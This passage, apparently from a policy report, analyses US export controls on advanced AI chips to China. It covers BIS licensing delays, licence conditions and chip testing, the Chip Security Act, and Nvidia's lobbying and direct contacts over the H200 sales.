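Nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of 2024, as the middle row shows, before Jeffrey Kessler took charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in March 2025. This weakens the argument of critics, who usually compare the first row with the last and blame him. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, which points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day legal benchmark. But the benchmark applies to each application, and many can take longer than 90 days even if the average is 62. For example, the average is 62 days if 90 applications take 40 days each and ten take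 260.

The average also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so a case that officials set aside does not count until they decide it. BIS paused new applications in February 2025 for a policy review, then lifted and reinstated the pause several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export control agencies still issuing subpoenas despite employee departures, lawyer says* (2025). Transport Topics reported that when Kessler told staff a year later that there was no pause, some of them groaned. A person familiar with the bureau called that account of the meeting false.

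### What exporters report, and BIS's defence

Chip companies describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question, 56 per cent said their licences took more than 180 days on average, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. Companies whose main markets include China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, but there were only seven others.

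CSIS, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that three trade associations with an interest in faster licensing distributed the survey, that companies with bad experiences were more likely to reply, and that nobody could check the answers. Even so, the results are compatible with BIS's average, which covers everything from firearms to fracking equipment. A chip maker waiting for permission to sell to China is likely to be among the slow cases.

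The respondents also complained that BIS lacked staff with enough semiconductor expertise, which matters more here than the delays. Officials who don't understand a chip may request more information than they need or leave the application for someone more senior, while an expert could ask for the one missing fact and then decide. But difficult applications can take a long time even with good engineers, and national security may be better served by refusing an application slowly than by approving it quickly.

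A second survey, of 31 companies in July, produced similar complaints. Zheng (2026) reported the results in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* for the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms doing business in China. Only 30 per cent thought BIS followed its own procedures to a great or moderate extent, while 47 per cent thought the other reviewing agencies did. The gap is only a handful of companies, and some of the companies may also have answered the CSIS survey.

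BIS says it is doing its job better than ever. It reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million the year before, and says it stopped rubber-stamping licences. It granted 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, and says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100. It blamed the 43-day government shutdown for slowing its work late in the year.

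The number of end-use checks, in which officials verify what foreign buyers do with goods, is a better measure of BIS's technical capacity than penalties are. One case, against the design-software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, and such cases usually take years to build. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, up from 1,509 in 2023. Only 54 of the 2025 checks took place before the goods shipped, so BIS mostly uses them to find out what happened, and seldom to decide whether to grant a licence.

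Good inspections also achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. A former official told CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that BIS enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that their directors did nothing. The account is anonymous, but it is consistent with one public fact, which is that BIS added no companies to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed. More engineers and inspectors would not have helped if their superiors had decided against new listings.

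### Surveys that companies must answer

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government send companies compulsory questionnaires, inspect their records and take sworn testimony to assess the industries that support national defence. Anyone who deliberately refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for Nvidia, so the main deterrent is the risk of prison for its executives. The act protects confidential answers from publication in most circumstances. Congress has to renew this power periodically, along with most of the act.

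BIS began with voluntary reporting. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to companies that made or bought chips. The department asked chip makers about their stocks, unfilled orders and production bottlenecks, as well as each product's three largest customers and their shares of its sales. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that she could compel answers if companies did not cooperate.

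More than 150 organisations replied, including nearly every large chip maker. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, said it had disclosed no data about individual customers. The department still learned enough about the shortage to report in January 2022 that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, and that the main bottleneck was factory capacity.

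The threat of compulsion got companies to reply but not to disclose the most sensitive information, and TSMC left out its customers' names. Officials could diagnose a shortage from totals alone, but they would need customers' names to find smuggled chips.

In January 2024 BIS began a compulsory survey to find out how much American manufacturers in industries such as cars, aerospace and defence depended on older types of chip made in China. That December Raimondo said that two-thirds of American products that use chips contained Chinese ones, and that half of the companies, including some in the defence industry, did not know where their chips came from.

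By compelling companies to respond, BIS therefore learned more about what they did not know than about what they had kept secret. A voluntary survey could not have shown that half of these companies lacked the information. But even a compulsory survey cannot collect records that nobody keeps. To track AI chips after the first sale, BIS would have to question later owners as well as Nvidia.

BIS has not announced a survey of this kind on AI chip exports. The two it began in fiscal 2025 concern munitions and the chemicals used to make medicines. A chip survey could ask designers for the planned specifications of products due in the next two years. Such information would have helped officials avoid setting limits just above the H20. BIS would have to present the survey as a study of the defence industry's capabilities, though it can also demand records under separate powers in the export-control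 statute.

Companies can reasonably object to handing over such plans because BIS might not keep them safe, and Chinese intelligence would want a file containing every American chip designer's plans. BIS's core computer systems date from 2006 and have had only patchwork repairs since, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). In June 2025 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) warned about how prepared the bureau was to deal with intruders.

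### Licence conditions and reports of diversion

BIS can also require companies to provide information as a condition of permission to export. Besides the details about buyers and remote users, the January 2026 rule requires a seller to explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to undisclosed users without permission. A seller in the United States has no obvious way to monitor what a customer in China does with those files, so this part of the certificate is closer to a promise about the customer's behavior than a verified fact.

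BIS says that it will routinely confirm the certificates' accuracy, using whatever methods it chooses. Its paperwork estimate is not reassuring, because it expected 100 extra applications a year to take 28.3 extra hours in total, or 17 minutes each. The bureau either badly underestimated the work or expected answers with very little detail.

Licence records also give only limited information about where chips go. Borman said that companies use only about half of the export licences BIS approves, and that the bureau did not get good data on actual shipments until George W. Bush's second term. It still lacks complete data on goods leaving other countries, and a chip that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China may never enter the United States.

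The November 2026 rule on remote access fills part of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but have to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS will therefore receive either an application or a report about most new chips going to these countries. A smuggler could still move to a sixth country. The reports are also useful only if someone compares them with customs records and asks about the differences.

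American export law generally does not require companies to report their own violations, though it is more lenient with those that do. It also lets companies design their own compliance programmes. The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff, investigating how American chips ended up in Russian weapons, found that BIS neither required specific elements in these programmes nor made companies submit them to outside review. The staff recommended that it do both. An outside reviewer could have asked who at Nvidia was responsible for passing on doubts about a customer. Lawmakers did not ask Nvidia's lawyer this until December 2026.

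### Paying whistleblowers

Employees sometimes know what their company has not reported. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward people who give BIS original information that leads to a successful enforcement case. They would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a $95 million fine like Cadence's, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million.

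BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips. It would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip and update the informant every 30 days. The bill provides for confidentiality and forbids employers to dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report violations. The money would come from a fund financed by export-control fines.

The rewards would separate an employee's interests from the company's. A sales manager who notices that a small Malaysian distributor has ordered enough chips for a large data centre may now stay quiet to protect a bonus. A possible payment of several million dollars would give the manager a financial reason to report the order. The financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays the same percentages and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2012, so the model has a good record of attracting tips.

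Whistleblowers would be less useful when officials are writing a rule. An engineer who knows that a new chip falls just below a legal limit but will serve Chinese customers very well has seen no violation, so he would earn nothing by telling BIS. The reward is also a share of the fine collected, so an informant at a big American manufacturer could expect to be paid, but an employee of a shell company that has already emptied its bank account would take a large risk for no reward. BIS would also need enough investigators to meet the 60-day deadline. The bill went to the House after the Senate vote, and it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add to the annual defence bill.

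### Testing chips before they leave

The January rule adds a source of facts independent of the company. The laboratory that tests each shipment of chips for China must be headquartered in the United States and test them there. Nobody based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country may control it. It may not own any part of the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the transaction, or gain anything from the sale except its testing fee.

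The exporter picks the laboratory, names it to BIS and submits its certificate before shipping. The rule does not explicitly say who pays, but the exporter hires the laboratory and would normally cover the fee. BIS does not accredit laboratories in advance, but it can disqualify one at any time and for any reason. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

This arrangement gives the laboratory a reason to please its client. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied the same problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported far more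 truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. BIS could cheaply do the same by paying laboratories from a fund financed by exporters, assigning each shipment to a laboratory at random and rechecking some of the results.

The laboratory checks that the chip's computing power, memory and link speed are no higher than the exporter stated. It picks a representative sample from each batch, so the exporter cannot hand over only its slowest chips.

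The rule does not say how big the sample has to be. If a share p of a large batch is faster than declared and the laboratory tests n chips at random, the chance that it misses all of the faster ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are faster and the laboratory tests 50, it will miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. It would have to test 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A small sample is enough to check the design, however, because a feature built into the design would be in every chip.

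Total processing performance (TPP) is difficult to measure directly because it is a theoretical maximum that real programs never quite reach. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 25,000, above the ceiling of 21,000, but runs the laboratory's test program at only 70 per cent of its maximum. The laboratory would measure 17,500, which is below the ceiling. It therefore has to calculate the maximum from the chip's clock speed and number of arithmetic units, and check whether software could later raise either. It would need the designer's help for some of this.

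The H200's published figures are well below the ceilings, so it will almost certainly pass the test. The test can catch a substitution or a secretly improved version, but it cannot determine the facts that critics of the H200 sales dispute, which are whether a Chinese military laboratory will use the chip, how well 10,000 of them work together, and where they will be a year later.

The requirement may also have a financial purpose. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so testing them in the United States brings them through American customs on their way to China. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips of this class, which allows the government to take a share of the sales. The test could still be useful, but a financial purpose would explain why the rule is so strict about where testing happens and gives so little detail on how to do it.

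A more useful programme would test what officials do not already know. Engineers at an Energy Department laboratory could link several hundred chips, run a realistic training job and a weapons-type simulation, and compare the results with those from older chips. They could also try to extract the secret keys that location checks depend on. Independent tests are more useful than the opinion of a company with a stake in the outcome only when the results are relevant to the decision.

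### The study in the Chip Security Act

Congress may soon order something closer to that. The Chip Security Act, best known for requiring exported chips to be tracked, would also make the Commerce Department study how to track them. In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a revised text as an amendment to the defence bill. Commerce would start the study with the State, Defense and Energy departments on the day the bill became law. It would identify ways to detect diverted chips, estimate their costs and recommend a set that was effective and technically feasible.

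The timetable is tight for a bureau that has lost a fifth of its staff. If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, the deadlines would fall as follows.

| Step | Time after enactment | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress | 210 days | Mid-July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Mid-September 2027 |
| Final rule and security requirement | One year | Mid-December 2027 |
| First study of possible improvements | Two years | December 2028 |

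The main report would be public, with a secret annex if necessary. Commerce would have to consult chip makers, security experts, universities and government-funded research centres. In the later studies, Commerce would also have to estimate the cost to a smuggler of defeating each method on a large scale. That estimate would have been useful in 2025, when Nvidia and its critics argued over whether smugglers could fool location checks.

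Commerce could choose among delay checks, audits and company statements that all chips are accounted for. It could accept such statements from American companies only if it found that they kept continuous and secure control of the chips, so this option would suit a cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give a dishonest owner time to move or replace chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem in the regulations.

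The study's conclusions would limit the requirement that follows. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with the study's recommendations. If Commerce concluded that only audits and company statements were feasible, it would have no duty to require delay checks. Companies that oppose tracking would therefore have good reason to focus on influencing the study.

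The text does not give Commerce the power to demand information from companies for the initial study. Once it was carrying out the security requirement, Commerce could keep a register of chips with their locations and current users, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designed, made, sold or guarded the chips. During the study, officials who wanted to learn whether an older AMD processor can support location checks would have to rely on AMD's cooperation or use another legal power, such as a survey under the Defense Production Act.

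The duty to report diversion is also weaker. The 2025 bill required exporters to tell BIS about credible evidence that their chips had been diverted. Under the June text, the final rule "may" require reports when a safeguard fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Commerce would not have to mandate any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, which removes the industry's strongest argument, that redesigning a chip takes time.

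The amendment also addresses some wider questions about export controls. Commerce would assess each year how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones. It could waive the security requirement if, among other conditions, the safeguards placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The Defense Department would report annually on how China's Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles, uses AI and exploits American and allied chips. The Rocket Force is only one part of the Chinese military, but the reports would give Congress regular evidence on a subject chip makers know almost nothing about.

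CBO estimated a modest cost of $12 million, but that was for the March version, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CBO also expected private companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which the law treats such a duty as a major burden, because the information would be readily available to them. That assumption seems optimistic, since half of the companies in the 2024 survey did not know where their own chips came from.

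On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed to enter the final defence package, according to Eastland. People familiar with the talks said the bill had changed little. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the President has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that lawmakers were still arguing over provisions on Israel in early December.

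## How companies reach decision-makers outside the committees

If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department will have to consult chip makers about tracking. Nvidia already approaches policymakers without being asked. Its chief executive talks to the President, its general counsel calls the head of BIS, and its lobbyists try to persuade Congress.

### Lobbyists, lawyers and a chief executive

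Nvidia had four lobbyists in 2022 and spent $90,000 on lobbying. By 2025 it had 34 and spent nearly $5 million, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Its sales of less advanced chips to China brought in about that much every five hours in the three months to October 2026, by Eastland's figures. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose board has included Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, since 2018, spent another $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025.

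A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) told CBS News that Nvidia came to dominate the group and vetoed even conciliatory phrases such as "we recognize your national security concerns". The official was anonymous, and the SIA did not respond to the account. If the account is accurate, lawmakers who heard from both Nvidia and the SIA mostly heard Nvidia's views from both, rather than the broader view that an association of competing companies ought to provide.

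Lobbying has had mixed results in Congress. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to strip the annual defence bill of the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could, Eastland reported. Early in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block individual chip licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill, but it is now one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the defence package. Donations have not reliably won support either. Michael McCaul received more from the SIA's political fund than any other lawmaker, $11,000 over ten years, but his own bill originally limited industry to a third of the seats on BIS's committees.

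Nvidia has done better with the administration. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, Huang struck agreements with Trump, and Teter's team then worked out the details and secured the licences from BIS. Two people told CBS News that Teter sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, several times a day. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026) cites reports by CNN and the Financial Times that Teter helped shape the rules on Nvidia's access to China. Nvidia describes him as forthright and respectful.

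Chip executives also advise the President in official roles. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, served on President Biden's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Trump named Su and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to his own council in March 2026. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers the council's meetings but not Huang's one-on-one meetings with the President.

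### Committee advice and direct contact compared

| | Technical advisory committee | Direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Meets about four times a year, with 20 days' notice | A call or meeting the same day |
| Record | Minutes of attendance, discussion and conclusions, often secret | Whatever notes the participants choose to keep |
| Who else is heard | Rival companies, government engineers, sometimes academics | Anyone the official decides to ask |
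| Checking of claims | Other members can object, but BIS has few staff to test anything | Only if the official asks someone else |

Lobbying law requires companies to report each quarter what they spent, which issues they raised and which agencies they contacted, but not what they told officials. Advisory committees keep minutes, and although these may also be secret, an inspector general or a congressional committee can ask for them later.

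Neither route does much to check a company's claims. A committee at least includes competitors, and AMD's engineers would notice if Nvidia exaggerated how hard a safeguard was to build. They would have less reason to object if both companies wanted to avoid it.

### The H200 decision

Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025 and discussed export controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. Officials had already been considering H200 sales before the meeting, so the timing does not prove that Huang changed the President's mind.

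A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that officials had weighed options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything and overwhelming Huawei. Lewis (2026) notes in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* that Trump had also considered a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, which broke the news for Semafor, Albergotti (2025) called the decision to allow H200 sales an attempt at a middle ground. Such a compromise depends on which extremes people propose, so a seller benefits from asking for a lot.

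The main argument was that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Trump concluded from this that the H200 carried a lower security risk, according to the same person in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The claim is about systems, and Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking many together, as it does with the 384 chips in its CloudMatrix 384. Feith, who wants tighter controls, compared Huawei's best chips with Nvidia's leading ones. The H200 is no longer among Nvidia's leading chips, so his comparison does not refute the White House's claim.

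Feith's figures on quantity are a better objection. If Huawei can produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much computing capacity as the United States in 2026, most Chinese companies cannot buy its systems, however good they are. Nvidia and AMD also applied for licences to sell 3.4 million chips to China, which suggests that Chinese buyers were far from satisfied with domestic supply, although the two chip makers may have asked for more than they expected to get.

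Huang and other technology executives also argue that exports keep foreign customers reliant on American technology and pay for research, Cyprus Mail reported. Tom's Hardware put the H200's performance at roughly six times the H20's and reported that the H200, unlike most Chinese chips, runs CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI developers already use. Developers who stay with CUDA are less likely to write software for Huawei's chips.

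The two arguments are hard to combine. If Huawei's systems are good substitutes, access to the H200 adds little to China's military power, but Chinese customers also have little reason to depend on Nvidia. If they do depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, Huawei's systems are poor substitutes and the H200 gives China something it lacks. Nvidia's defenders could answer that Huawei's hardware is comparable and that CUDA is expensive but possible to replace. American AI developers who have moved models between different makers' chips could have estimated the expense, but the public record does not show whether anyone asked them.

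Dependence also requires China to buy the chips. After meeting Trump, Huang told reporters he was unsure whether Beijing would let companies accept the H200. In late February a senior Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped selling them there.

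Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had testified that Trump personally negotiated the government's 25 per cent share of the deal with Huang. According to Meeks's statement in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Teter had warned Nvidia that it could not legally hand over its profits, so the administration used a tariff instead. This is an opponent's summary of closed testimony, but if it is right, the government negotiated a financial stake in the sales before its agencies had settled the security conditions.

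### The negotiation over customer checks

BIS issued its rule on 13 January 2026 and said it followed from Trump's announcement. The agencies still had to agree on conditions for each licence. Around this time Kessler sent Teter the proposed security conditions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. He combined their comments into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several government agencies.

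According to the summary, the companies proposed changes to the conditions, but it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of them, as Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) pointed out. The committee's Republican majority made a stronger claim in its heading, which says that Chinese military companies helped write the conditions.

Semafor, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, described a January call that may be the same one. Teter told more than a dozen officials that he had met with Trump and Huang about the sales. "He wants this to go fast," he said, according to people with access to a detailed account of the call. The draft conditions would have required sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping any chips and to vet buyers who wanted more than a few thousand. Teter reportedly called the cloud requirement a deal-killer. Nvidia wanted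 the vetting threshold raised to tens of thousands of chips.

That difference matters because a company with 20,000 H200s could, in about a month, perform as many calculations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Ten months later, the government's remote-access rule set the licensing threshold at the equivalent of only about 760 H200s. Even the government's January proposal was several times looser than that rule.

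Nvidia had a reasonable argument as well as a commercial interest. In a statement quoted by Capacity, it said that conditions must be "commercially practical" or the market will keep moving to foreign suppliers. A condition that no buyer accepts amounts to a ban, and Nvidia was well placed to find out what buyers would accept. But the buyers knew that Nvidia would pass their answers to Washington, so they had a strong incentive to describe any check on their customers as unacceptable.

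In early February, about two weeks after the government had said it would approve the licence for a sale to ByteDance, Nvidia had still not agreed to customer checks, according to Freifeld (2026) in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew the terms. Huang's access to Trump may have brought a fast decision in principle, but negotiating the details was still slow.

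BIS told Semafor that agencies routinely work with individual companies on licence conditions, which often change in response to legitimate business concerns. It added that the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments approve the final versions. After Teter's testimony, Commerce called the practice longstanding and said it had produced "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". The case for discussing conditions with applicants is convincing, because an agency that never did so would impose some that nobody could meet. But asking an applicant to gather the views of Chinese buyers, some of which the Pentagon lists as military companies, is harder to call routine.

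The approval of four departments is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, sometimes over other agencies' objections. It cites The Information's report *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which drew on three people. This is compatible with approval by all four departments, because an agency can object and later give way. An official who wanted to refuse an H200 licence could appeal through the usual stages, but the last appeal is to the President, who had already announced the sales. In practice, the departments could argue about the conditions but had little hope of stopping the sales altogether.

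Outsiders cannot tell who won the argument over customer checks because the licences are confidential. But the January rule requires sellers to list some remote users, so Nvidia did not avoid such checks entirely.

Later evidence raises doubts about how well the checks work. Meeks said Teter was unaware of Nvidia inspecting any H200s after they reached China. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s the month before, although the university was on an American export blacklist. According to the committee's summary, Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries that press reports described as possible smuggling fronts. Asked about this, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Such diversion would matter if officials approved a sale because the buyer was an internet company and the chips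 then went to a weapons laboratory in the same city.

### Nvidia's contacts over Megaspeed

Direct access is harder to defend when officials are investigating one of the company's customers. In late summer 2025 Singapore police questioned an executive of Megaspeed, the data-centre company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* reports that Teter then called Kessler to ask whether BIS was involved, citing people familiar with the call who spoke to Bloomberg. BIS was not involved.

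According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter has since confirmed under oath that he spoke to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. When he asked them about the investigation, they told him that sharing such information would be "highly unusual". Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to share it. No public evidence shows that Nvidia learned anything it should not have.

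Nvidia says it contacted Commerce to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Teter testified that he understood his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on". He may have been trying to do both, but a supplier that could face penalties should not ask investigators what they know. Most exporters also could not have reached the head of BIS to ask.

The contacts did not give officials complete information about Nvidia's sales either, since its disclosures about Megaspeed were reportedly short by 50,000 chips. Teter testified that he ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, four months after the date Nvidia gives for ending them. Both dates could be right if sales stopped first and a formal ban followed. He also said that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that resell its chips about the block, which could explain how Megaspeed was still importing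 thousands of Nvidia processors in November.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Nvidia's contacts at Commerce could not prevent the November rule, because other departments took over. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely distance themselves from their own rules in a press release, and WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government was divided.

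CNN's sources also said that Commerce had resisted the restrictions for some time, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for them, according to Asianet Newsable's account of the CNN report. Trump said that either Bessent or Lutnick wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up". He was talking mainly about how fast Commerce should have acted against Megaspeed. If he was right, the two disagreed about diplomacy, and better knowledge of chips would not have settled the disagreement.

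The staff who classify chips, read licence applications and inspect foreign data centres work at BIS. The Wire China reported that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise by September 2025. The Treasury has less experience with chips, but it enforces financial sanctions and its staff know how to trace a company's owners. Much of the rule depends on tracing ownership, because it covers data centres that serve companies with Chinese parents. BIS staff probably did more of the drafting than the press release suggests, since the rule amends ten parts of the bureau's regulations, which outsiders would have found difficult to do alone.

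Companies seem to have had less influence over the rule on remote access to GPUs than over the H200 conditions. Industry generally expected some of the rule's revisions but not others, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and that companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. If engineers from cloud companies had seen a draft, they might have warned that a Chinese customer could spread its work across unconnected operators. They might also have lobbied for a higher limit, or told their customers to rent more before the rule came out.

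It is also unclear why the government acted when it did. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy surrounding Huang, who had resigned days earlier and has since returned. Officials had known about remote access for three years, so new technical evidence is unlikely to have prompted the rule. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, still called it the first good-faith effort in a year and a half to close loopholes.

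Even when officials outside BIS write a rule, BIS still has to process the new licence applications, read the monthly reports and find the violators. Its leaders reportedly opposed the rule, and it has lost many of its licensing staff. The Treasury can get a limit on computing power into the regulations, but it needs BIS to find out whether a data centre in Malaysia is exceeding that limit.

### When a phone call is better than a committee

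Officials can often get technical facts in time only by contacting companies directly. Nvidia was producing the A800 within about a month of the October 2022 rule, less than the usual gap between two committee meetings. An official who wants to know whether a new chip falls under a limit, or whether a factory can disable a feature before the next shipment, has to ask the company that makes the chip. Companies can also speak more freely about unreleased products when no competitor is present.

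A conversation can also improve a condition. The January rule requires sellers to verify what Chinese customers do with AI models. An Nvidia engineer could have warned officials that sellers would struggle to do this, and officials could have written an enforceable condition instead. Sending every question to a committee would not remove the bias, because committee members who represent companies have interests too.

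The main objection to direct contact is that people who understand the military risks may be absent. In December 2026 Huang told lawmakers that he was not familiar with the military uses of his technology and would defer to the government on them. He also said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). A year earlier he had been discussing export controls with President Trump. He could tell Trump about Nvidia's products and competitors, but someone else had to explain what a Chinese weapons laboratory might do with an H200. Bloomberg's source said officials considered the views of security hawks. It is not known whether Trump heard those views from anyone who could challenge Nvidia on technical points.

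A former Commerce official told CBS News that during the Biden administration a senior colleague asked about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips, and Teter told the colleague that he "didn't know what he was talking about". This is a single anonymous account, but an official without an engineer to advise him would find such an answer hard to challenge, even if he was right.

Access is also unequal. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the H200 approval, according to The New Republic, which is strongly critical of Trump. The timing does not show that the gift affected the decision. But a university laboratory, a freight forwarder or a small cloud company could not have given as much, and they have had few other ways to be heard since BIS cut back its public committee sessions.

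A dated note of each call would remove some of these dangers without slowing anything down. In the United States, lying to federal officials about something that matters to their work is a crime, even in an informal conversation, but prosecutors have to prove what the person said. The note would give them evidence and let an engineer at another agency check the company's claim the next morning.

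## Designs for a permanent assessment body

An engineer at another agency can check a chip maker's claim the next morning only if he understands chips, has the clearance to read the file and can get hold of the product. BIS, the Pentagon's science board and the industry committees each have some of what he would need, and a permanent office could bring it together. Whoever designs the office has to decide:

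- where it sits
- who appoints and pays its members
- whether it has full-time staff
- which secrets they may read
- whether it can compel companies to answer
- who may put questions to it
- how long it has to reply
- what it publishes
- whether officials must respond to its findings

Governments and experts have tried or proposed very different designs. Congress ran the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1972 to 1995, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how it worked. *U.S. Economic Security*, a November 2025 report by a task force at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, recommends an Economic Security Center at the Commerce Department. The *Global Technology Leadership Act*, a 2023 Senate bill that has not become law, would create an Office of Global Competition Analysis. *Securing America's Future*, by academics in the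 National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, reports on a one-year trial funded by the National Science Foundation.

Japan has the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a private body funded by fees and sales. The European Union has a Dual-Use Coordination Group, in which national officials meet the European Commission, the EU's executive, to discuss exports of goods with both civil and military uses.

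| Model | Who does the work | Who sets the questions | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | Committee chairs, its board or its director | Subpoenas |
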